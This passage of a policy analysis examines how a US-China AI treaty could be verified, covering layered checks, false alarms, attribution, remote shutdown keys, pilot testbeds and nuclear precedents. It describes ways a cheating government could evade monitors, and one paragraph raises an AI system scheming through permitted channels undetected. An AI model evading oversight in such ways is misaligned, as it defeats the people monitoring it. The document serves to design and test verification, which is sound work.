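American law offers a precedent by treating nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them. But much AI research happens in public, and the same method may improve both a medical model and a dangerous one. It is also hard to predict what a proposed study will lead to, so a cautious reviewer would block a lot of harmless work. The least intrusive measures on the list, whistleblower channels and automated review of code on large monitored clusters, are also among those Scher finds most useful. A treaty could start with these and leave researchers' own devices alone. This approach would miss more small experiments, but stopping those would require monitoring many innocent people.

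### How far access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart's claim is convincing for physical facts. Inspectors can count chips, watch a door and notice a broken seal. But they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it, and reading the code and logs to find out would expose the secrets that the technical methods are designed to protect. Even full access to known sites also doesn't reveal hidden ones.

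The number of inspectors needed depends on how many sites hold the chips. Suppose every monitored site had 30 resident inspectors, as Votkinsk did. If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips were held in sites of 100,000 chips each, monitoring them would take about 6,000 inspectors. With 1,000 chips per site, it would take about 600,000. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. This supports Scher and Thiergart's advice to concentrate AI chips in a few data centres.

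Inspections would cost roughly $10 billion a year in today's money, assuming one escort for each of the 6,000 inspectors and the INF agency's estimated budget per employee. That is under 2% of what the chips would cost at the price of an H100. Finding thousands of people who understand data centres, and whom a rival would admit for years, would be much harder than paying for them.

Secrecy would also limit inspectors' access. Soviet inspectors watched an American factory in Utah that had made motors for a banned missile. The factory still made other rocket motors, so its owners put a double fence around the part where the banned missile's motors had been made. Scher and Thiergart similarly want AI data centres built away from sensitive military sites and other computing. A data centre already inside a military base would be very hard to open to a rival.

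Inspector access works best when the rule is simple enough that inspectors don't need to know what the chips compute. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chips must be switched off if no available method can show that their work is permitted, and inspectors or approved devices then check that they stay off. Seals, cameras and a power meter are enough for this check, and the IAEA already has more than 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities. The two governments could begin this way while engineers finished the network taps and other equipment, but every 100,000 H100s switched off would leave about $3 billion of hardware idle at 2025 prices.

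## Combining the checks and judging a mismatch

No single method is reliable enough for a treaty between rivals, so a verifier would use several together. Baker and colleagues arrange them in six layers. Three are equipment: security features in the AI chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could test all four claims from the first section by itself, so a prover would have to defeat all six to hide one violation. The table gives the methods for the equipment layers.

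| Layer | Declared work is true | Declared models meet the rules | Known sites do nothing else | No hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features in AI chips | Signed logs of each job | Tests in the chip's protected area | Logs that the owner can't leave incomplete | Chips locked against forbidden work |
| Network taps | Comparing recorded traffic with the declaration | Tests on separate, trusted computers | Looking for traffic that no declared job explains | Tracking chips from factory to disposal |
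| Power meters and other sensors | Re-running samples on trusted computers | Tests on separate, trusted computers | Comparing power use with the declared work | Sealed servers locked against forbidden work |

The human layers don't need separate methods, because an engineer or an intercepted message can expose a breach of any of the four claims.

The last column is weaker than it looks because all three entries depend on tracking chips. Taps and meters can't find a hidden site, so Baker and colleagues fill those cells with other methods. Locks would make a hidden site useless for forbidden work, but only after inspectors had found the chip factories and the older chips that have no locks.

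### What several checks catch together

Suppose three checks catch a certain violation with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 30%. If they are independent, so that one check's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail, the chance that at least one catches it is

$$1-(1-0.5)(1-0.5)(1-0.3)=82.5\%.$$

Three mediocre checks can therefore make a fairly good one, provided that they all look for the same violation.

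Real checks often share weaknesses. If the first two rely on the same evaluation facility and always fail together, the second adds nothing and the total falls to 65%. Or suppose there is a 20% chance that the prover can defeat all three at once, perhaps by bribing the guards who protect the equipment. The total is then 0.8 × 82.5%, or 66%. More checks with the same weakness could not raise the total above 80%, so the verifier would do better to add one that doesn't depend on the guards.

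The six layers share several weaknesses. Taps and sensors both need guarded buildings and trusted computers, and all three human layers work less well if a government confines a project to a small, loyal group. Cankaya also notes that a prover can build a replica of the verifier's system, practise on it in secret, and cheat only once it has a reliable method. Ordinary tests could greatly overstate the chance of detecting such an attack. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some methods so that experts can look for flaws, and keeping others secret so that a cheater can't prepare for them. Secrecy suits intelligence work better than it suits devices in the prover's own data centre, because the prover will insist on examining those devices.

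The layers can also strengthen one another. To defeat the checks built into chips, a government might have to alter a chip's design, and any employee who knew about the change could become a whistleblower. A manufacturing specialist told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally know, because several levels of staff have to approve such a change.

### Deterring a cheater who has to stay hidden

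A treaty can work without catching every violation if the risk of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Cankaya takes the condition for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied the kind of covert adversary that Shavit also assumes. The threat works when

$$p\,C > G,$$

where $p$ is the chance of being caught, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain from cheating. With an 82.5% chance of detection, the cost has to be at least 1.2 times the gain. With a 30% chance, it has to be 3.3 times the gain.

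This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even when caught. If the verifier notices early enough to stop the project, the cheater gains only by escaping detection, and the condition becomes $p\,C > (1-p)\,G$. With $p$ at 82.5%, a penalty of about a fifth of the gain is then enough, which is almost six times smaller than the penalty needed when the cheater keeps the gain.

A lead in AI might still outweigh any penalty. A government might expect such a lead to bring lasting military superiority, after which nobody could punish it, so the expected penalty would shrink as the gain grew. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers monitoring most plausible when neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last. If a large lead were decisive, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring. Deterrence therefore suits rivals who expect to stay roughly level, but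 it is very poorly suited to a state that believes it is months from permanent dominance. The verifier would have to stop such a state before it succeeded.

Deterrence may also fail against an AI system that acts on its own. In the comments on *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, the online version of Cankaya's draft, one reader points out that the draft assumes a cheater who minds being caught. A model that schemed through permitted channels might not be deterred, and its traffic would still match the hashes.

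### Ten false alarms a day

Cankaya expects a treaty to require millions of checks a day. Suppose the verifier makes one million, and one in 100,000 honest records fails because of a technical fault. An honest prover would cause ten alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. The treaty would soon collapse if the verifier treated every alarm as cheating, but a verifier that got used to dismissing alarms could mistake a real violation for another malfunction.

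Readers of Cankaya's draft think a cheater could keep its violations within the usual rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. One reader says the least specified part of the proposal is attribution, which means establishing whether an alarm came from an error or from cheating.

How much a cheater could hide depends on the false-alarm rate. The table assumes one million checks a day, a prover that falsifies 0.1% of its records, and a test that detects every false record.

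| Honest records that fail the test | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |

At the lowest rate, a violation of this size would be obvious within a day. At the highest, it would add only 10% to the usual number of alarms, so the verifier would have to know that number quite precisely to notice the violation. The readers' objection is therefore strong for software that judges what a conversation was for, which could easily be wrong 1% of the time. It is much weaker for exact comparisons, such as matching a hash. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the whole system before using it, to learn what typically causes false alarms.

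Adding checks produces more false alarms. If each of the three checks in the earlier example gives a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in 14% of months. Requiring two alarms in the same month would reduce this to 0.7%, but would also cut the chance of catching the violation from 82.5% to 40%. One alarm should therefore be enough to start an inquiry, but an accusation should require support from a second, independent source.

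### From a repeated test to political talks

Cankaya argues that the two governments must agree in advance on stages of disclosure and investigation, and that these must always end by attributing the problem to either error or malice. Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. With a few additions from other proposals, the procedure could run as follows:

1. **Repeat the test.** Random hardware faults will disappear. They should be rare anyway, since Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation, which is less than one a day among a million devices. A software bug or a false record will produce the same mismatch again. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify* suggests that a neutral party's computer inside the secure facility could then judge how serious the problem is.
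2. **Ask for an explanation.** The prover's engineers might show, for example, that a software update changed how the chips round numbers.
3. **Investigate more intensively.** The verifier tests more records, chips and staff at the suspected site. The IAEA sometimes responds to an unclear finding by having a facility's whole nuclear inventory measured again. This is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.
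4. **Disclose more.** The tests may release more than "pass" or "fail". People may also examine the code, starting with the prover's own employees. The prover takes a real risk here, because a few kilobytes can contain a valuable algorithm.
5. **Inspect the site jointly.** AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, question them and examine the equipment by hand.
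6. **Consult politically.** Senior officials decide whether there was a violation and how to respond.

Nearly all alarms should be resolved at the first or second stage, before any politician hears of them. Past arms treaties used permanent consultative commissions for this kind of work. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 study by Krass, who thought these commissions might be the most important form of cooperation between the parties. Krass wanted highly qualified experts to deal promptly with misunderstandings and technical violations, with the aim of preserving the agreement.

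The commission would also need to acknowledge uncertainty. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical evidence. The treaty could require the commission to report, along with its conclusion, every explanation it has not ruled out.

A guilty prover will try to delay. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, and that nuclear inspectors already treat refusal as a sign of something worse. The verifier would then have to prove only that the prover missed the deadline for explaining a mismatch, not that the mismatch was deliberate. This is probably the best available answer to the attribution problem, although an honest prover could also miss the deadline if the fault is hard to find.

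It may also be unclear whether to blame a cloud company, its customer or the government. Baker and colleagues would require cloud companies and governments to report violations, which they should normally notice before a foreign verifier does. A company that reported its customer would probably be innocent, while failure to report would suggest that the company was involved.

How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. In early 1963, seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. Daley recalls that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Governments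 can limit such arguments by agreeing beforehand how large a violation the system has to catch, how quickly and with what probability.

### Stopping a violation in time

Daley says that a verifier who discovers a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model has had no warning. In the earlier example, 10,000 diverted chips need 29 days to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP. A verifier who tests records once a month will notice the diversion after about 15 days on average, so a two-week investigation would end just as the run does. With daily tests, the investigation would end around day 15.

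Baker and colleagues estimate that testing twice as often costs about twice as much. They also see little point in saving a few hours on tests if the political talks take days. Deadlines for each stage of the investigation may therefore matter more than faster tests.

The verifier could also demand a pause, in which the prover switches off the suspected chips until the investigation is over. Baker and colleagues reserve this for extreme cases because of the cost. But at the rental price they use elsewhere, $2 an hour for an H100, a week's pause at a site with 100,000 chips would waste about $34 million, roughly 1% of the chips' purchase price. That seems cheap enough to pause a single site before a joint inspection, perhaps with compensation if the prover is innocent. The cost to customers who depend on the site could be much higher, though, and the pause would not stop a run at a hidden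 site.

After a confirmed violation, Daley would begin with measures such as tighter inspections or suspended market access. Baker and colleagues list responses as severe as sanctions, cyberattacks and military strikes, though they hope the threat of these would make them unnecessary. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, because a state could otherwise commit a series of violations that are each too doubtful to punish but add up to a serious one.

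### Who may switch the chips off

The simplest switch is the power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to every chip in a data centre from a single point, and regard this as a reliable last resort when other checks leave doubt. Four of the eight treaty proposals they compared include kill switches among their hardware controls.

A remote switch is much more dangerous. A government that controlled it could disable its rival's data centres during a military crisis, and so could a hacker who stole the access codes. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

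Suppose the prover, the verifier and a neutral body each hold a digital key, and each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. If any one key could shut down the chips, a thief would have about a 3% chance of gaining control each year. If shutdown required two keys, the chance would fall to about 0.03%, assuming independent thefts. If it required all three, the prover could block its own punishment by withholding its key. Requiring two of the three looks like the best rule, but the neutral body would then have the deciding vote in every dispute and would face enormous pressure from both governments.

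Expiring licences could also shut down a rival's chips. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version that lets the verifier see the licences but not block them. Some of the prover's chips would issue all the licences, and the verifier would monitor everything those chips sent. The prover would keep spare issuing chips in secure locations, in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

That version seems more acceptable for a first treaty, combined with a requirement that the prover cut a site's power when the agreed procedure calls for it. Inspectors could watch the shutdown. A prover that refused would be openly breaking the treaty, and the other government could respond without having to prove anything about secret computations.

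### How governments could misuse verification

Combining the layers also lets the verifier combine what each one reveals. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Together with satellite images and data on power use and hiring, the reports might show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Better AI could later extract more from stored reports.

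Daley describes a cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and the treaty's critics then demand more access. Adding layers of verification could make this cycle worse. Daley wants the inspected side to be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on, but admits that such checks can't limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

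Governments could also use the verification system against people in their own countries. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own treaty would create some pathways to authoritarian rule. An agency able to monitor and switch off every large data centre could use treaty enforcement as a pretext to favour certain companies or shut down a critic's online service.

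Baker and colleagues' main safeguard is to cover only large-scale computing, which leaves small companies and individuals alone. A treaty with a low compute ceiling would give up much of this protection. Another safeguard is to separate investigation from punishment. The IAEA mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves enforcement to states. Copying this arrangement for an AI treaty would be difficult, since the United States and China can each veto the Council's decisions.

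## Turning prototypes into equipment both governments accept

Any procedure for judging a mismatch assumes that the equipment works and that both governments believe its readings. By December 2026, no device had met both conditions for an AI treaty. Some of the parts are already on sale, but their makers designed them for owners who want them to work, not for governments that might tamper with them.

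| Method | Furthest stage so far | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, seals and cameras | Routine use | Nuclear sites |
| Satellite search | Routine use | One small test, reliable only above 10 MW |
| Location by signal delay | Product | Nvidia's optional software, which can show a chip's country |
| Attestation by the chip | Product | Cloud security, where the machine's owner isn't the suspect |
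| Network taps | Product for stock exchanges; AI pilot under way | Hashing at one server; a software simulation of the Secure Gateway Device |
| Re-running a model's answers | Laboratory test; pilot under way | Models with up to 30 billion weights |
| Re-running training | Laboratory test | Exact repetition of any step for a model with 1.6 billion weights |
| Bandwidth caps | Laboratory test | Separating training from inference |
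| Power sensors | Laboratory test | Single chips, and simulated data centres |
| Memory wipes | Laboratory test | A Raspberry Pi, and speed measurements on an H200 server |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Laboratory test | Whole-number versions of models with up to 400 billion weights |
| Guarantee processor | Design, with one early prototype | Power measurements only |
| Secure evaluation environment | Design | A small prototype of one component |

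Existing products can show roughly where a chip is or what software it loaded. The methods that could show what a rival's chips computed are mostly still laboratory prototypes. They would also have to be combined, and the combined system could fail even if each part works. For example, a network tap might group packets in a way that the re-execution software can't match to individual answers.

### When the equipment could be ready

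In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimated how long each would take to develop. In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 of them by technology readiness level, a nine-point engineering scale that runs from a bare concept (1) to a system in service (9). Ansari calls mechanisms at levels 7 to 9 "currently deployable" and those at levels 4 to 6 "near-term". Mechanisms at levels 2 and 3 still need research, and those at level 1 are speculative.

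| Method | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Ansari, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | High feasibility, under 1 year | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Bandwidth caps using outside equipment | High, under 1 year | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | High, 2 to 4 years | Near-term for software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
| Re-running parts of training | Medium, 1 to 5 years | Needs research |
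| Guarantee processors | Medium, 2 to 5 years | Needs research |

The two rankings are similar, and most of their apparent differences come from how much security each assumes. Scher and Thiergart allowed two to four years for location checks, and Nvidia announced its location software 13 months later. But their estimate assumed a private key that a government couldn't extract from its own chips, and Nvidia's software doesn't provide such a key.

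Ansari's rating for re-running training already looks a little harsh. It implies that no working prototype exists, but two 2026 projects, OPEN-1B and CertiSum, can repeat real training steps exactly. Ansari's main complaint still holds, because neither has worked on anything close to a frontier training run.

Two reports from July 2025 differ more sharply. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues give no dates, but warn that cheaters will probably be able to get around both chip-based and external checks until research makes substantial progress. Both can be right, because a competent team could install network taps within months and a hostile government could then find a way past them after a year of trying.

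Estimates for a complete system differ by several years. Harack and colleagues expect rules about data centres to be verifiable after five years of serious effort, while Ansari estimates that the most important treaty mechanisms will take six to eight years or more. Most of that gap comes from the choice of hardware. Ansari does not list network taps, and allows 18 months to four years to develop new chip features and another four years for the new chips to spread. On that timeline, work begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

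Ansari also estimates how long a few manufacturers will dominate advanced chipmaking, which makes it possible to require new features in every chip. This leverage erodes by about 2032 in the pessimistic case and 2036 in the optimistic case, so even the fastest programme would finish around the earlier date. External devices are much less affected by this deadline because they don't require new chips.

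Experts also disagree about whether the trusted execution environments in today's chips are good enough. An article in Lawfare calls them "probably enough to get us started" and argues that the method OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated could work at scale today. Ansari thinks using them to verify AI work for a government still requires research, and Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. For a treaty between rivals, the cheap physical attacks that researchers published in 2025 are a strong reason to side with the sceptics.

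Five years seems a fair estimate for a system of external devices, if governments pay for it and let engineers into real data centres. Much shorter estimates probably leave out the time needed for attackers to find flaws and engineers to fix them.

### The first pilots

Amodo is building its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The pilot combines network taps with the DiFR test of a model's answers, which researchers had mostly tested separately, so it could show whether a recording made at the cable contains everything needed for the re-run. Amodo is also working on power analysis and tap design.

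Lucid Computing, a startup, is concentrating on attacks. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for its country. The cluster's operator has agreed to let Lucid install verification equipment on systems that do real work. The equipment includes several hardware-based methods, which Lucid can combine to test a particular claim. According to Amodo, the racks contain H100 servers.

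The host institute controls the attacks and writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The institute and Lucid agree on publication rules before testing begins, and the published results will include failures. This is a much better test than the usual one, in which the inventors of a method also choose the attacks and tend to think of those they already know how to stop. It also resembles a treaty, where the people trying to defeat the equipment would run the building that houses it.

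Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to a smaller site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. The site has one equipment cabinet, with room for more, and Lucid doesn't guarantee any AI chips. Researchers could use it to practise fitting taps and power meters around a working data centre's cables and maintenance schedules, but they couldn't study a large training run there.

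Amodo's overview of its own pilot and Lucid's European testbed gives no results, budgets or staff numbers for either. The published measurements, such as the hashing speeds and memory wipes, come from Amodo's work on components. The field is small enough that about 40 people could discuss its direction at one workshop in Berkeley. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of Cankaya's proposal, attributes slow progress partly to a shortage of people and partly to the lack of a shared vision. Baker and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could fund more of this work.

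Some simple statistics show how much testing would be convincing. Suppose a red team makes $n$ separate attempts to cheat and the equipment catches all of them. If its true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of such a perfect record would be

$$0.95^{n}.$$

This falls below 5% at 59 attempts. To support a claim of 99% detection in the same way, the red team would need 299 attempts. Each has to be a serious effort, because 299 variations of one trick provide little evidence that the equipment would detect a different one.

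The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate, which would depend on how inventive the attackers were. Showing that fewer than one honest record in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 records without a failure. One chip generating 2,000 tokens per second could produce that many 600-token answers in 25 hours, so a pilot with a single rack could measure the false-alarm rate for its own chips and software fairly quickly.

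### What each government would need to see

A successful pilot in Europe would probably persuade some engineers in Washington and Beijing, but neither government would rely on a device for its security until its own experts had tried to break it. The design therefore has to be open. Cankaya published a draft architecture to invite this kind of scrutiny, citing "Cunningham's law", the internet joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Critics can then find mistakes on paper, which is far cheaper than finding them after the equipment is built.

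In a joint attack, American or Chinese experts who find a flaw in a network tap could report it or keep it secret so that their own government can use it later. They have some reason to report it, because a flaw that lets one country cheat will usually let the other cheat too. Harack and colleagues suggest repeated bug bounties, which pay anyone who finds a flaw. Bounties would attract researchers from other countries who have no reason to keep a flaw secret, although a security service could easily offer them more than the prize.

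The two countries also need common standards for which packets to hash together, what a training record contains and how large a rounding difference is acceptable. Without them, an American tap and a Chinese evaluation computer could both work correctly and still produce results that don't match. Harack and colleagues want governments to support standards that work across borders, and companies to help write them. A company that installs such equipment for its customers or its own regulator would then already have much of what a treaty requires.

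Test results from American chips don't automatically apply to Chinese ones. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips may round differently, draw power in different patterns and use different network equipment. Both pilots use Nvidia chips, and Amodo's overview mentions no plans for Huawei's. An American government would want proof that the verification equipment can catch cheating on Huawei's Ascend chips, which China increasingly uses. Beijing would want its own specialists to run the same tests on Nvidia's chips in the United States.

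Two further items on Harack and colleagues' research list could make armies more willing to take part. In the first, rival states would jointly make simple verification chips in a factory that uses older technology, so that neither has to trust the other's product. In the second, a data centre would be housed in shipping containers. Inspectors could examine the equipment at an agreed place and set up continuous monitoring, and the army could then move the containers to a secret location. Nobody yet knows whether the monitoring would remain reliable after the move.

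### Two nuclear precedents

Amodo recommends two nuclear programmes as models. One is Project Vela, which began under ARPA (now DARPA) in 1959, about four years before the United States had a treaty to verify. It funded research on detecting nuclear explosions, including underground tests by their seismic waves and tests in space by satellite. The United States launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963, a week after the treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water came into force.

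The Joint Verification Experiment came much later and required cooperation. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because of doubts about measuring the size of Soviet explosions. The Americans preferred CORRTEX, a method in which they buried a cable close to the bomb and calculated the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up. The Soviets preferred to measure seismic waves from a distance, which was less intrusive.

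In 1988 the two countries tried both methods on two explosions, one in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from each country brought their instruments to the other's test site. In 1990 the governments signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty finally came into force that December.

An AI version could be modest. Each country would provide a few racks of its own chips, and both countries would attach their equipment to both sets. The chips would run a model that anyone can download, so a leak would reveal nothing valuable. The host would also run some forbidden jobs, and a neutral team would keep a sealed list of when they ran. Afterwards, everyone would open the list and compare it with the alarms the equipment raised.

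A joint AI experiment would be harder to interpret than the 1988 one, which measured a single number, the power of an explosion. A government can hide a training run in many ways, and it would have good reason not to reveal its best method during the experiment. The experiment could still show that the equipment works on both countries' chips and doesn't leak secrets. It would also let engineers from both countries practice working together, in case they later have to investigate an alarm.

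### A joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers

Researchers from China and the United States have begun to write about this together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors, including Wang Dong and Lu Chuanying from China and Jeffrey Ding from the United States. It draws on past cooperation between the two countries and discusses how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

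They sort verification into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Audits and inspectors seem to belong to oversight, cryptographic evidence to proof, and devices in chips and data centres to infrastructure. The evidence supports calling these approaches complementary. For instance, cryptographic proofs can protect a model's weights but can't reveal an undeclared building, while an inspector can find the building but can't protect the weights.

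Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research that both trust. They stress that the methods differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Their paper is meant to support dialogue and binds neither government, but it gives officials a common vocabulary from experts in both countries, so they don't have to negotiate one themselves.

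Another Chinese researcher, Dong Ting, argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, on the website of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), that nobody should have to take a developer's records on trust. Dong points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, and recommends records that show which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A treaty verifier would want similar evidence. Showing it to American officials would be a much larger step for Beijing than showing it to an independent laboratory in China.

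### What the two governments have discussed

Official talks have moved in the same direction but have not come close to verification. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington issued no parallel statement at first. This left some doubt at the start about how firmly both sides were committed to the dialogue.

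On 28 July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to back international work on tools for controlling how fast AI research becomes automated. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Institute for Progress later put the number of signatories at more than 1,300.

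The statement calls for tools but doesn't describe any, and it doesn't commit the companies to slow down or to admit inspectors. The Institute for Progress goes further and recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to build the technical capacity together.

Experts in an unofficial US-China dialogue warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met on 20 September. The two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety, and a proposal emerged for a system to report AI incidents that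 threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026).

*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI was on the agenda again later that month, when Xi spent three days at the White House. The understanding on human involvement in military decisions followed in November.

None of these steps includes verification. An alert system can be useful without it, because a government that has lost control of an AI system has a strong reason to tell its rival that no attack is under way. But the rival can't tell from an alert alone whether it is true, or conclude from silence that nothing has happened. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies today, and give only a "maybe" to whether they could after five years of work.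 The military understanding is even harder to verify, for the reasons that apply to weapons in general.

Sharing knowledge is easier. Harack and colleagues think agreements to do so can already be verified, as long as the sender can tolerate the risk that the recipient will misuse the information. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes exchanging methods for testing whether a model can invent pathogens or evade human control, through official talks or, when the subject is less sensitive, unofficial ones. Verification research might fit this kind of exchange, since designs for a tap reveal much less than designs for a model.

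Trust is hard to build even within one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. A treaty would require more trust, because rival governments would have to examine each other's secret models.

### Whether a deal is attainable, or wise

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), adds that independent auditors could check limits on developing and releasing frontier AI. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) also argues that a pact could work without trust if it includes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

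Whether restraint is rational depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose it assigns a value of 3 to mutual restraint, 1 to a race between both sides, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If racing alone is worth only 2, because a dangerous AI system also threatens the country that builds it, holding back is better if the government thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, and a treaty without verification will fail.

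Verification changes the second case. Suppose the verifier catches secret racing with probability $p$, early enough for the other country to catch up and leave both with 1. If a successful secret race is worth $G$, cheating is the worse choice when

$$G(1-p)+p<3, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{G-3}{G-1}.$$

The required chance of detection rises from 33% when $G$ is 4 to 78% when $G$ is 10. People who expect AI to bring decisive power can therefore agree with everyone else about how well the equipment works and still reject the treaty.

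Many American politicians worry that restraint would hand the lead to China, and Baker and colleagues quote senior legislators from both parties saying so. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States could regulate frontier AI by itself, without China's agreement, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved its lead. This would avoid foreign inspectors, but it depends on China staying behind. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip industry, and the growth of Huawei's sales makes that a serious objection.

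China has its own reasons to hesitate. If it is behind when a treaty begins, a freeze could keep it there. Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist checks that give chip-producing states control over their computing. Baker and colleagues describe a Chinese retreat from stricter AI safety proposals, amid arguments that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The American fear is almost the same, which suggests each government might relax if it could see that the other had stopped.

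A more hopeful article on the Tsinghua CISS website finds that the two countries are beginning to agree on the importance of AI safety and urges both governments to move quickly. The forum essay *Local detours on a narrow path* points out that the IAEA already inspects China's civil nuclear sector under treaty, working alongside Chinese regulators that aren't independent of the Party. Civil reactors are less secret than military AI, but the example shows that Beijing doesn't reject foreign inspectors on principle.

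American advocates of a deal mostly want time. The Center for American Progress argues that methods for controlling AI can keep up with its abilities only if the two countries slow the race, and it hoped the September meeting would begin that slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) was more cautious before the summit, though its full title also advises against counting them out.

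Governments don't have to settle this dispute before they pay for research. Tests of taps and re-execution would cost far less than a treaty and would leave both countries free to refuse one. Joint work could teach a rival how to defeat the equipment, and a government could use endless research as an excuse for agreeing to nothing, but those risks seem acceptable for simple devices with public designs. If the two governments start only in a crisis, they may want a treaty within weeks and have little more than inspectors, seals and the off switch to enforce it.
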